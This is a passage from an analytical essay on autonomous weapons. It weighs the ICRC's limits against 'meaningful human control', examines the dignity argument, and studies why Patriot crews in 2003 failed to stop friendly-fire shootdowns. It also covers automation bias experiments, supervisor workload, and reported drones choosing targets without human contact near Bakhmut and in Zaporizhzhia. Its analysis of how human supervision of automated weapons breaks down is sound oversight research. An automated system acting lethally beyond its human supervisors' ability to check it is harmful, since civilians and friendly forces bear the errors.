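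The ICRC's limits are easier to check than the campaign's standard of meaningful human control. An investigator can establish whether a target was a military radar or whether the permitted time had run out, but two honest investigators could disagree about whether control was meaningful. However, the campaign's standard covers arrangements that a list of limits might miss. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* raises concerns about software that recommends targets, which armies have used in Gaza and Ukraine. The ICRC's position paper does not cover such software. Yet a person who approves its recommendations without examining them may have no more control than someone who launches an autonomous weapon.

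### The dignity argument

In a joint appeal in 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

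Heyns's report contains a fuller version of this argument, drawing partly on *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) by the philosopher Peter Asaro. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person owes that person's life some consideration, and must judge that the reasons for taking it are strong enough.
2. Only a human being can give a life this consideration. Machines, as Heyns puts it, "lack morality and mortality".
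3. When a weapon picks out a person by matching sensor readings to a target profile, no human being considers that person's life.
4. The person therefore dies without the consideration they were owed. This wrongs them in a further way, even if they were a lawful target and the attack harmed nobody else.

Asaro similarly argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. In his view, nobody can delegate that decision to an automated process, so any death caused without it is arbitrary. Heyns points out that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball was out, but not decide court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence.

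The four steps do not yet justify a ban. Suppose human guards on a border would kill ten people in a year and automatic guns would kill eight. If being killed without human consideration is one wrong among others, saving two lives might outweigh it. Heyns mentions an argument that armies could have a duty to use machines that comply with the law better than people do. Anyone who would still ban the guns has to treat the wrong as overriding the lives saved. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes this attitude to law in general, holding that legal principles derive from fundamental moral ones and are not open to reinterpretation when they impede a new weapon. Many people hold absolute rules like this, such as the rule against torture. But in this example two more people would die under a ban, and they could reasonably ask why the rule should outweigh their lives.

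### Artillery and mines

A gunner who shells a line of trees ten kilometres away neither sees the people the shells kill nor considers them individually. If this does not wrong them, it is hard to see why sending an attack drone to search the same trees would.

The best answer is that the gunner's side decided to attack whoever was in that place at that moment, based on what it knew about them. A shell does not search for anyone, but with a searching drone the choice of who dies comes later, when the software finds a match. A person could often have made that choice if the drone had sent back a picture. Heyns objects to delegation partly because it rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible".

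This answer works well for a drone that roams a valley for an hour. It works less well if scouts have just counted twelve enemy soldiers, and nobody else, among some trees, and a commander sends a drone to search there for two minutes. The commander has considered those twelve about as much as an artillery officer would have before shelling them. The dignity argument therefore either rules out a good deal of ordinary shelling or allows some tightly limited weapons that find and attack people. Its defenders could accept that shelling unseen people wrongs them too. They would then need another reason to ban only the drone, such as the danger that weapons that recognise people will spread to police forces and armed groups.

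Mines are less of a problem for defenders of this view, because most states have banned the kind that people set off. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), regards such mines as autonomous weapons because a footstep is enough to set them off. Heyns, citing Asaro, counts the absence of a human decision among the reasons for the ban. The ICRC's history of the treaty puts more weight on harm to civilians. In 1996 states agreed to fence and monitor minefields and limit how long some mines stayed active, but a year later most decided this was not enough for mines that target people. The ban is therefore a good precedent for prohibiting a weapon that people set off, but weak evidence that states accept the dignity argument.

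### Whether a human killer is any better

The victim is dead whether the killer was a soldier or a machine. The soldier may also have acted out of hatred or panic, and Heyns accepts that machines would not act from either.

Defenders can answer that a person may be wronged even when the outcome would have been the same. A court that convicts a guilty person without a hearing wrongs that person, even if a hearing would have led to the same verdict. The comparison is imperfect because a sniper does not give an enemy soldier a hearing either. But the sniper can at least recognise that the target is a human being and ask whether killing them is necessary.

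Heyns adds that people sometimes show more mercy than the rules require. A sniper who may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier washing in a river might decide not to. This argument is weaker than the comparison with the court because it depends on results. Engineers could program a machine to spare anyone who is not holding a weapon, and it might then spare more people than snipers do. The comparison with the court would apply even if machines killed fewer people.

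This view is awkward for those who think human approval is enough. If the victim is owed real attention, a hurried approval provides little more of it than an autonomous weapon does. A pilot who approves five targets in a minute while flying a fighter gives little consideration to anyone in them.

### Whether a target profile is a decision to kill

A person who writes a target profile also makes a decision about what to attack. An officer who sets a drone to attack adults carrying rifles in a certain valley before dawn has judged that there is good enough reason to kill people who fit that description. The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack.

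Owuamanam answers that nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" at the moment a life ends. The officer has judged only a description, which leaves out whatever might make someone an exception. A man with a rifle, for example, may be a shepherd guarding sheep from wolves. An officer who gives the same order to human soldiers also judges only a description, but each soldier can still look at the man before firing.

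This answer is much less convincing when the description fits only one person. Suppose an officer spends a week considering whether to kill a particular enemy general, then sends a drone to search for the general's face. The officer has weighed that life more carefully than most soldiers in combat could. People could disagree about whether the drone is an autonomous weapon, since a person chose the individual. If it is, the ICRC's ban would cover it, because its target profile represents a person. The better objections to this attack are that the software may mistake someone else for the general, or that the general may have surrendered since the launch. Supporters of the ICRC's ban therefore need more than the dignity argument to defend all of it.

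### If the radar has a crew

Suppose three soldiers are sitting in a radar truck while a drone searches the valley for the truck's radar signal. The ICRC's proposed ban on attacking people would not prohibit the strike, because the signal triggers it, not the soldiers' presence. The limits on area, time and nearby civilians would still apply. The ban would apply if the drone used the soldiers' body heat to detect when they had climbed back into the cab, or if it stayed after the strike to chase survivors.

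The dignity argument doesn't distinguish so neatly between people and objects. It applies to three soldiers in a truck as much as to three on foot, because the software doesn't weigh the lives of either group. The ICRC acknowledged this difficulty in a background paper (ICRC, 2021), which quotes an earlier study's finding that ethical concerns could also arise over "inhabited military targets, such as military aircraft, vehicles and buildings". The paper also quotes a 2018 ICRC report, which suggested that such concerns might limit even weapons used against equipment, depending on the danger to human life.

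Someone could defend the distinction by saying that the attacker wants to destroy the radar and merely accepts that the crew will die. The commander would be just as satisfied if all three crew members were away. But this doesn't answer the original complaint that nobody has considered whether these particular soldiers should die.

A better defence is that the commander knows a lot about the people who will die. A radar of that model probably has a crew of about three, and they are almost certainly soldiers taking part in the fighting. The commander can consider their deaths before launch, much as an artillery officer would. A commander who sends a drone after "armed men" knows far less about who they will be and how many it will find.

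The crew also have a way to escape that people on foot do not. If they switch off the radar, the drone may lose its target, and if they leave the truck, it will not follow them, even if it cannot recognise surrender. A person whom a drone identifies by body shape cannot stop matching the description. But the crew must know that the drone is coming and have time to get clear, and a wounded soldier lying in the cab cannot escape this way.

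Anyone who finds these defences too weak could bar machines from choosing targets with people inside. Machines could still choose among missiles, uncrewed drones and unattended radars, but a person would have to choose every tank, ship or crewed aircraft. A person could look at live video of the radar truck, consider that soldiers were probably inside, and choose it as the target. The drone could then finish the attack even if it lost its link.

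This line fits the dignity argument better than the ICRC's does, but it would restrict armed forces more. A drone usually cannot tell whether a closed cabin is empty, so commanders would have to assume that someone is inside. A warship's automatic gun could still shoot down missiles, but its crew would have to approve firing at a piloted aircraft diving towards them. The ICRC's rule avoids these problems because designers and commanders only need to check what sets the weapon off. However, it would protect the three soldiers on foot but not in the truck.

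## Can a supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

Supervision prevents a wrong attack only if the supervisor notices the mistake and stops the weapon before it hits. Those who think a veto is enough expect trained operators to manage this when they have time, but those who want a person to approve every attack doubt it. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. The inquiries explain why the crews didn't hold fire, although they could have.

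### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

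The software already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so anyone who took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol was counting the same fact twice.

The RAF's board of inquiry found faults on both sides. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the wider air traffic.

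The crew had also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute was therefore enough time to avoid the mistake, but only if the crew held fire while their screen showed a missile heading for them.

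In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, gives the time to decide as less than ten seconds. Hawley may have counted from a later point than the British board did. A crew with a minute might have time to radio a neighbouring battery, but a crew with ten seconds can do little except accept or reject what the screen shows.

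It is also unclear whether the crew wrongly approved the launch or failed to stop an automatic one. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved it. Hawley later blamed both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless someone stops it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that they had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

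### The safeguard that failed eleven days later

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they kept the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then track and classify a target, but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, reported it as an incoming missile, and the command centre also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, which says the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and reports that the centre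 then ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Hawley describes the last step differently. Radar interference had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired.

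If the newspaper's account is right, a person ordered the attack because several crews had made the same mistake. The crews' agreement was weak evidence if the same thing had misled them all, as with the snipers and machine-gunners in Khowst. If Hawley is right, nobody meant to attack. There seemed to be an approval step, but the order that released the missiles sounded like an order to get ready. An approval command needs to mean only one thing, whatever mode the weapon is in.

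The inquiries also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considered the board's recommendation unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias.

### Why the crews believed their screens

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriots had hit eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged.

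With so many friendly aircraft, even very accurate software will produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented figure). Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew who know only that the software is right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft will trust its alarms far too much. In the war itself, two of the eleven engagements by American Patriots, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

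The Army had given its crews little reason to doubt the software. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that operator training never included this information. For twelve years, training had focused on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track everything in the air had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

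Boredom made this worse. A general who asked Hawley for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People's attention to a monitoring task can decline after as little as thirty minutes, according to research reviewed in the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). A drone supervisor on a long patrol would face the same problem.

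### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, is easier to measure in an experiment than in a war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States.

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's, then did five practice rounds with feedback.
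2. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, which came at random from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and also varied at random whether the advice was correct.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it. In control rounds they got no advice and their first answer stood.

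Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They changed it more often when the task was harder, when the adviser was well tested, and when they had done badly in practice. A well-tested human persuaded them more often than a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still in training, the AI persuaded them more often than the human.

With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it. The pattern is only a correlation, but it suggests that a short introductory course might make a supervisor's judgement worse.

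These figures do not show how often people would attack the wrong target. Changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one, and participants had good reason to want advice, since even during practice, with no time limit and a clear view, they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but a trained operator would presumably do better than chance and might rely on advice less.

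In another respect, the experiment may understate the problem, because participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first. *Autonomous Horizons* reports that faulty advice makes people more likely to err, and that software works much better when it criticises a decision a person has already made. A drone could show its supervisor an unlabelled image and reveal its own classification only after the supervisor has said what the image shows. But that takes time, and the supervisor may have other drones to watch.

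### How many aircraft one person can check

Suppose, with invented figures, that each aircraft proposes one attack every 120 seconds on average and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up is

U = ns / T

where n is the number of aircraft, s the length of a check and T the time between proposals from each aircraft. Four aircraft take up 67 per cent of the supervisor's time, and six take up all of it. Eight would need 133 per cent, so the checks fall behind.

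With eight aircraft, eight proposals arrive every two minutes and the supervisor can check six. If each attack needs approval, the backlog grows by two every two minutes. After half an hour, thirty proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes before the supervisor starts checking it. By then the target may have gone. If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor objects, at least a quarter of them happen unchecked.

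Even four aircraft can be too many, because proposals arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a check starts is Us / [2(1 − U)], or 20 seconds for four aircraft. The check takes another 20 seconds, so a supervisor who has 30 seconds to veto each attack will often be too late, despite being free a third of the time. The table shows how often this happens if the supervisor takes proposals in order and finishes every check.

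| Aircraft | Supervisor's time needed | Checks finished too late with 30 seconds to veto | With 60 seconds | With 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 21% | 1% | Almost none |
| 4 | 67% | 54% | 17% | 2% |
| 8 | 133% | Nearly all, once a queue builds up | Nearly all | Nearly all |

A supervisor with eight aircraft could do better by skipping expired proposals, but at least a quarter of all proposals would still go unchecked.

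The number of aircraft a person can manage also depends on what the aircraft are doing. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that a pilot can manage one aircraft when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when the aircraft are patrolling fixed areas. Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of its CCA drones, adds that a pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give only one command every five minutes. In that time, even a single aircraft on the invented schedule above would propose two or three attacks.

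### Telling a clever manoeuvre from a fault

A supervisor has to judge whether the aircraft is working properly, as well as read the target correctly. An ordinary autopilot follows fixed rules, so the pilot can assume a fault if it does something unexpected. Newer software finds its own way to carry out a task, so an unexpected move may be a good one. Search says no current guidance teaches operators to tell whether a surprising aircraft is "smart or broken".

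The problem came up on the first live flight of the software that CCA drones share. The aircraft only had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area, which meant choosing which way to turn. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. A software expert was on call during the flight, but a pilot in combat will not have one and may not have a safe heading ready either.

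If a drone approaching the mobile radar suddenly turns towards a road, it may be avoiding a missile that the supervisor cannot see, or it may have lost the radar truck and begun following a bus. A supervisor who overrides every unexpected move will sometimes send the drone back into the missile's path, but never overriding them will sometimes let it hit the bus.

The drone could be free to manoeuvre but required to hold fire after any manoeuvre its supervisor does not understand. Holding fire would usually do little harm in an attack on a parked radar, but it could be a serious disadvantage in air combat, where an unexpected turn may be what puts the drone in position to shoot first. This rule also works only if the drone waits for the supervisor's answer before firing. If the drone fires unless the supervisor vetoes the attack, the supervisor has to interpret the manoeuvre before time runs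 out.

Search recommends that the Air Force use simulations and tests to estimate how likely an aircraft is to behave well at each kind of task, and count the operator's spare attention as part of the risk. This would help a supervisor decide in advance which tasks to delegate. It would help less with judging a particular turn, because even if nineteen in twenty surprising turns are sound, the supervisor still has to recognise the one that isn't.

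### What would make supervision work better

The table suggests that giving the supervisor longer to object helps a lot, provided the supervisor can keep up on average. The extra time also lets the software correct itself, as it probably would have done with the Tornado. But people do not always use the time they have. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, almost five minutes passed before the carrier group's watch officer gave an order to hold fire. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the IFF equipment and data link had been unreliable for weeks.

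Assigning fewer aircraft to each person is the simplest remedy and the easiest to enforce. In the example, with a one-minute deadline, going from four aircraft to two cuts late checks from 17 per cent to 1 per cent. But the air force then needs twice as many supervisors, and a person with less to do may pay less attention. A supervisor whose two aircraft propose an attack once an hour would be in much the same position as the bored Patriot crews.

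Better training should help, since the inquiries blamed the old training heavily. The Army's own board thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. But the Army found the training hard to fix. In 2006 it tested improved Patriot software and a new command post designed to give crews a fuller picture. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still too frequent. Instructors had completed the training events without getting crews to the required standard. Hawley calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense. Training also cannot make up for a bad display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users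 such as pilots.

Another remedy is for a drone to report how likely it is to succeed. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated surveillance drone that does this. The drone learns a model of how its actions affect its surroundings and uses the model to predict the results of its plan. It then reports a level of confidence that the plan will achieve the outcomes its user has specified. The reported confidence changed with the drone's ability to do its job, including in different winds. The paper also cites an earlier study in which similar reports helped people decide which delivery tasks to give simulated vehicles and which to refuse.

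Such reports would help in deciding whether to send a drone out in a gale, but they are less useful for catching a wrong target, because the confidence comes from the same model that may be mistaken. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a confidence score based on those criteria would presumably have been high. The crew would have learned more from a display that explained why the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile and warned that IFF often fails. The Defense Science Board found that the main IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

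Most of these remedies depend on decisions made long before anyone supervises an attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, so the military should certify the weapon before awarding a contract. A crew in the field can switch off half its drones, but it cannot redesign the screen or add a delay that the software does not allow.

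### What this means for approval

All this evidence also counts against requiring human approval. If the British account of the Tornado is right, a crew considered the target and fired on it. In the F/A-18 case, the missiles could not be launched without an order, and someone gave it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to choose an answer themselves, and advice still changed it in nearly a quarter of cases. Neither the inquiries nor the experiment compared people who must approve an attack with people who can veto one, so they don't show that the first group catches more mistakes.

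Approval does have an advantage in the workload example, because attacks that nobody has checked go ahead under a veto but not under approval. Eight aircraft produce 240 proposals an hour, and the supervisor can check 180 of them. Suppose one proposal in twenty is wrong, spread evenly, and a check catches two mistakes in three. The supervisor then checks nine wrong proposals, stops six and lets three through. The 60 unchecked proposals include three more mistakes, so a veto allows six wrong attacks an hour and approval allows three. If automation bias is so strong that a check catches only one mistake in three, a veto allows nine and approval allows six. Approval still prevents three wrong attacks an hour, but it also holds up 57 good ones.

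Approval loses that advantage over a veto if the supervisor hurries. A supervisor who cuts each check from 20 seconds to 15 can get through all 240 proposals without making any attack wait. A person then approves every attack, but this prevents no more wrong attacks than a veto with equally hurried checks. To keep the benefit of approval, commanders have to let the queue grow or send fewer aircraft.

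An air force could measure how reliably its operators catch wrong targets by inserting known mistakes, such as an airliner labelled as a bomber, into exercises and counting how many the operators reject. The test would have to include long quiet periods and sudden rushes, and the operators should not know when the mistakes are coming.

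## What happened when drones chose their own targets

A supervisor can correct a drone only while the two are in contact. In 2024 Ukraine reportedly sent ten drones, with no communication link to anyone, to hunt Russian soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone that had no antenna for contact with an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Much of what people believe about both attacks is inference, because nobody was watching through the drones' cameras.

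### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist disclosed the Ukrainian attack on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at an event that Ukraine's embassy held in London. By this account, the attack took place about two years earlier and went roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the crew programmed ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors.
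2. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine.
3. They switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software on board searched a set area for targets.
4. They attacked what they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off.
5. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

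Only the last step describes something people saw, and Kokhanovskyy is the only public source for it. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported that his statements were still the only evidence that soldiers had died this way. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako thinks it probably won't (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

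Kokhanovskyy claims first-hand knowledge of the test, though his present company did not take part in it, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to loosen its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. His story may still be true, but he has a reason to make autonomous drones sound deadly because he sells them.

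He told New Scientist that "everything it sees will be killed," but by his own figures the ten drones hit only about three recorded targets. The others may have crashed, missed, run out of battery or struck something that had already been hit. One academic who spoke to the magazine concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). That is possible, and it would explain why the test was a one-off, but the army may equally have stopped for legal or political reasons.

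The later flight could not show whether the soldiers were armed, wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them, or whom the drones had flown past. The camera images that triggered each attack would have answered some of these questions, but the drones did not transmit them. Mako expects this to be a general problem, since a drone with no link leaves no operator's log or video feed for investigators to check.

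### Ukraine's stated ban

Ukraine says it does not allow attacks like this, but accounts of the rule differ. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits any use of AI in that stage. Taken literally, that would ban terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use constantly, so the ministry's rule more likely concerns who verifies the target. UNITED24 Media adds that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, which suggests the ban is an internal rule and fairly easy to change.

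It is also unclear whether the rule existed in mid-2024. The test may have come before the rule, been exempt from it or broken it.

In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target from a database, lock on to it and strike, with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine's forces are testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from these tests. They are hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must verify each target, unless the rule exempts tests.

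Senior Ukrainian officials are pushing for more autonomous drones. Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets by themselves. When the cabinet agreed to let developers train drone software on combat data, Fedorov described making drones more autonomous as the government's task, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Officials at the embassy event in June said the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies. So although the ban may restrain Ukrainian units now, it is weak evidence of what they will do next year.

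### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left far more physical evidence. About half a dozen Molniyas, cheap Russian fixed-wing drones, flew towards the city in a group. The operators had aimed one at a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, whom The Insider names.

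The claim that this drone chose its own target comes from a New York Times investigation in August, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their findings, each of which supports a different part of the claim.

| What the Ukrainians found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
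|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drone by radio | Whether it chose a target or just flew to a fixed point |
| A camera and a small Nvidia computer | The drone could process images in flight | Whether it used them to navigate, to follow a chosen object or to search for one |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way by comparing them with the view below | Who chose what it would hit |
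| Code specifying kinds of object to attack | It could pick out objects of those kinds by itself | Whether it had picked one before it hit the wall |

The computer is the weakest evidence, although it has attracted the most attention. Russia has put the same model, the Jetson Orin, in a version of its Shahed attack drone. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* thought it only guided that drone in its last moments. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage were Jetson Orins, but photographs cannot show what software a computer ran.

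The code is the best evidence, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Ukraine's account of it. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other Molniyas, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Some evidence from before the strike supports Ukraine's account. Three days earlier, a Ukrainian drone specialist known as Flash had warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a computer but no antenna.

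Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, people made much of the targeting decision. They sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software was reportedly trained to recognise things such as propane tanks. If the drone could attack a tank only at that station, the software chose where on the target to strike. That choice still matters, because hitting a propane tank does more damage than hitting a car wash. But it is much closer to a person picking a radar and leaving the approach to the aircraft than to a drone searching a city for something to attack. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it saw on the way, the software was choosing the target.

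Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Some of the drones failed to explode, so investigators could test how much the software controls the choice of target. For example, they could feed it video of a street with a propane tank but no petrol station and see whether it would attack.

### What the wall shows

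The three people died because the drone hit a wall before it reached the station, not because software mistook them for something else. Perfect recognition of propane tanks might therefore have made no difference. The public accounts don't establish why the drone failed to clear the building. It may have misjudged its height or position, or it may have locked on to a tank beyond the building and steered straight at it. In the second case, choosing the target contributed to the crash.

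Debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on target recognition, but navigation can easily cause more errors. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 drones reach the right place and the other 20 crash on the way. If the software then picks the right object 95 per cent of the time, the result is 76 hits, 4 wrong choices and 20 crashes. Perfect recognition would prevent the 4 wrong choices but none of the crashes. If six such drones fly together and fail independently, the chance that at least one crashes on the way is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. Most crashes over fields would harm nobody, but crashes in a city would be more likely to hurt people.

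Autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. But a success rate measures only how many drones hit their intended targets, not where the others came down. Judging whether a weapon's effects are predictable, as the ICRC wants users to do, requires knowing both.

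A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building and climbed, or at least turned away from the people below. But piloted drones also hit buildings, and jamming could have cut the link just when the pilot needed it. The strike is therefore fairly weak evidence that software chooses targets badly, and much stronger evidence that it is dangerous to send explosives into a city when nobody can divert them.

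The drone might also have killed more people if it had worked, because its operators were apparently trying to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. People gave that order, whether or not it was lawful, and better software would only have carried it out more reliably.

### Earlier claims

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports a broader belief among experts that these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Both claims depend on how much proof is required to count an attack as autonomous.

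In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was using the V2U, an attack drone that searches for and selects its own targets, in the Sumy region, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). That September, Ukrainian media reported that V2Us with no communication link had attacked groups of people, including at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects these reports, but its summaries are computer-written and contain no forensic evidence. The analyst who discussed the Shahed's computer thought the V2U also used it for terminal guidance, in which case a person might have chosen the target.

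The Libyan case is older, and the evidence for it is weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it described as able to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked in autonomous mode, or that one had killed anybody.

### Arkin's case for the machine

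Neither Bakhmut nor Zaporizhzhia makes a good advertisement for autonomous weapons. But the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that such weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The right comparison is with real soldiers, not ideal ones, as Heller also argues. Arkin cites a US Army survey from 2006 in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.
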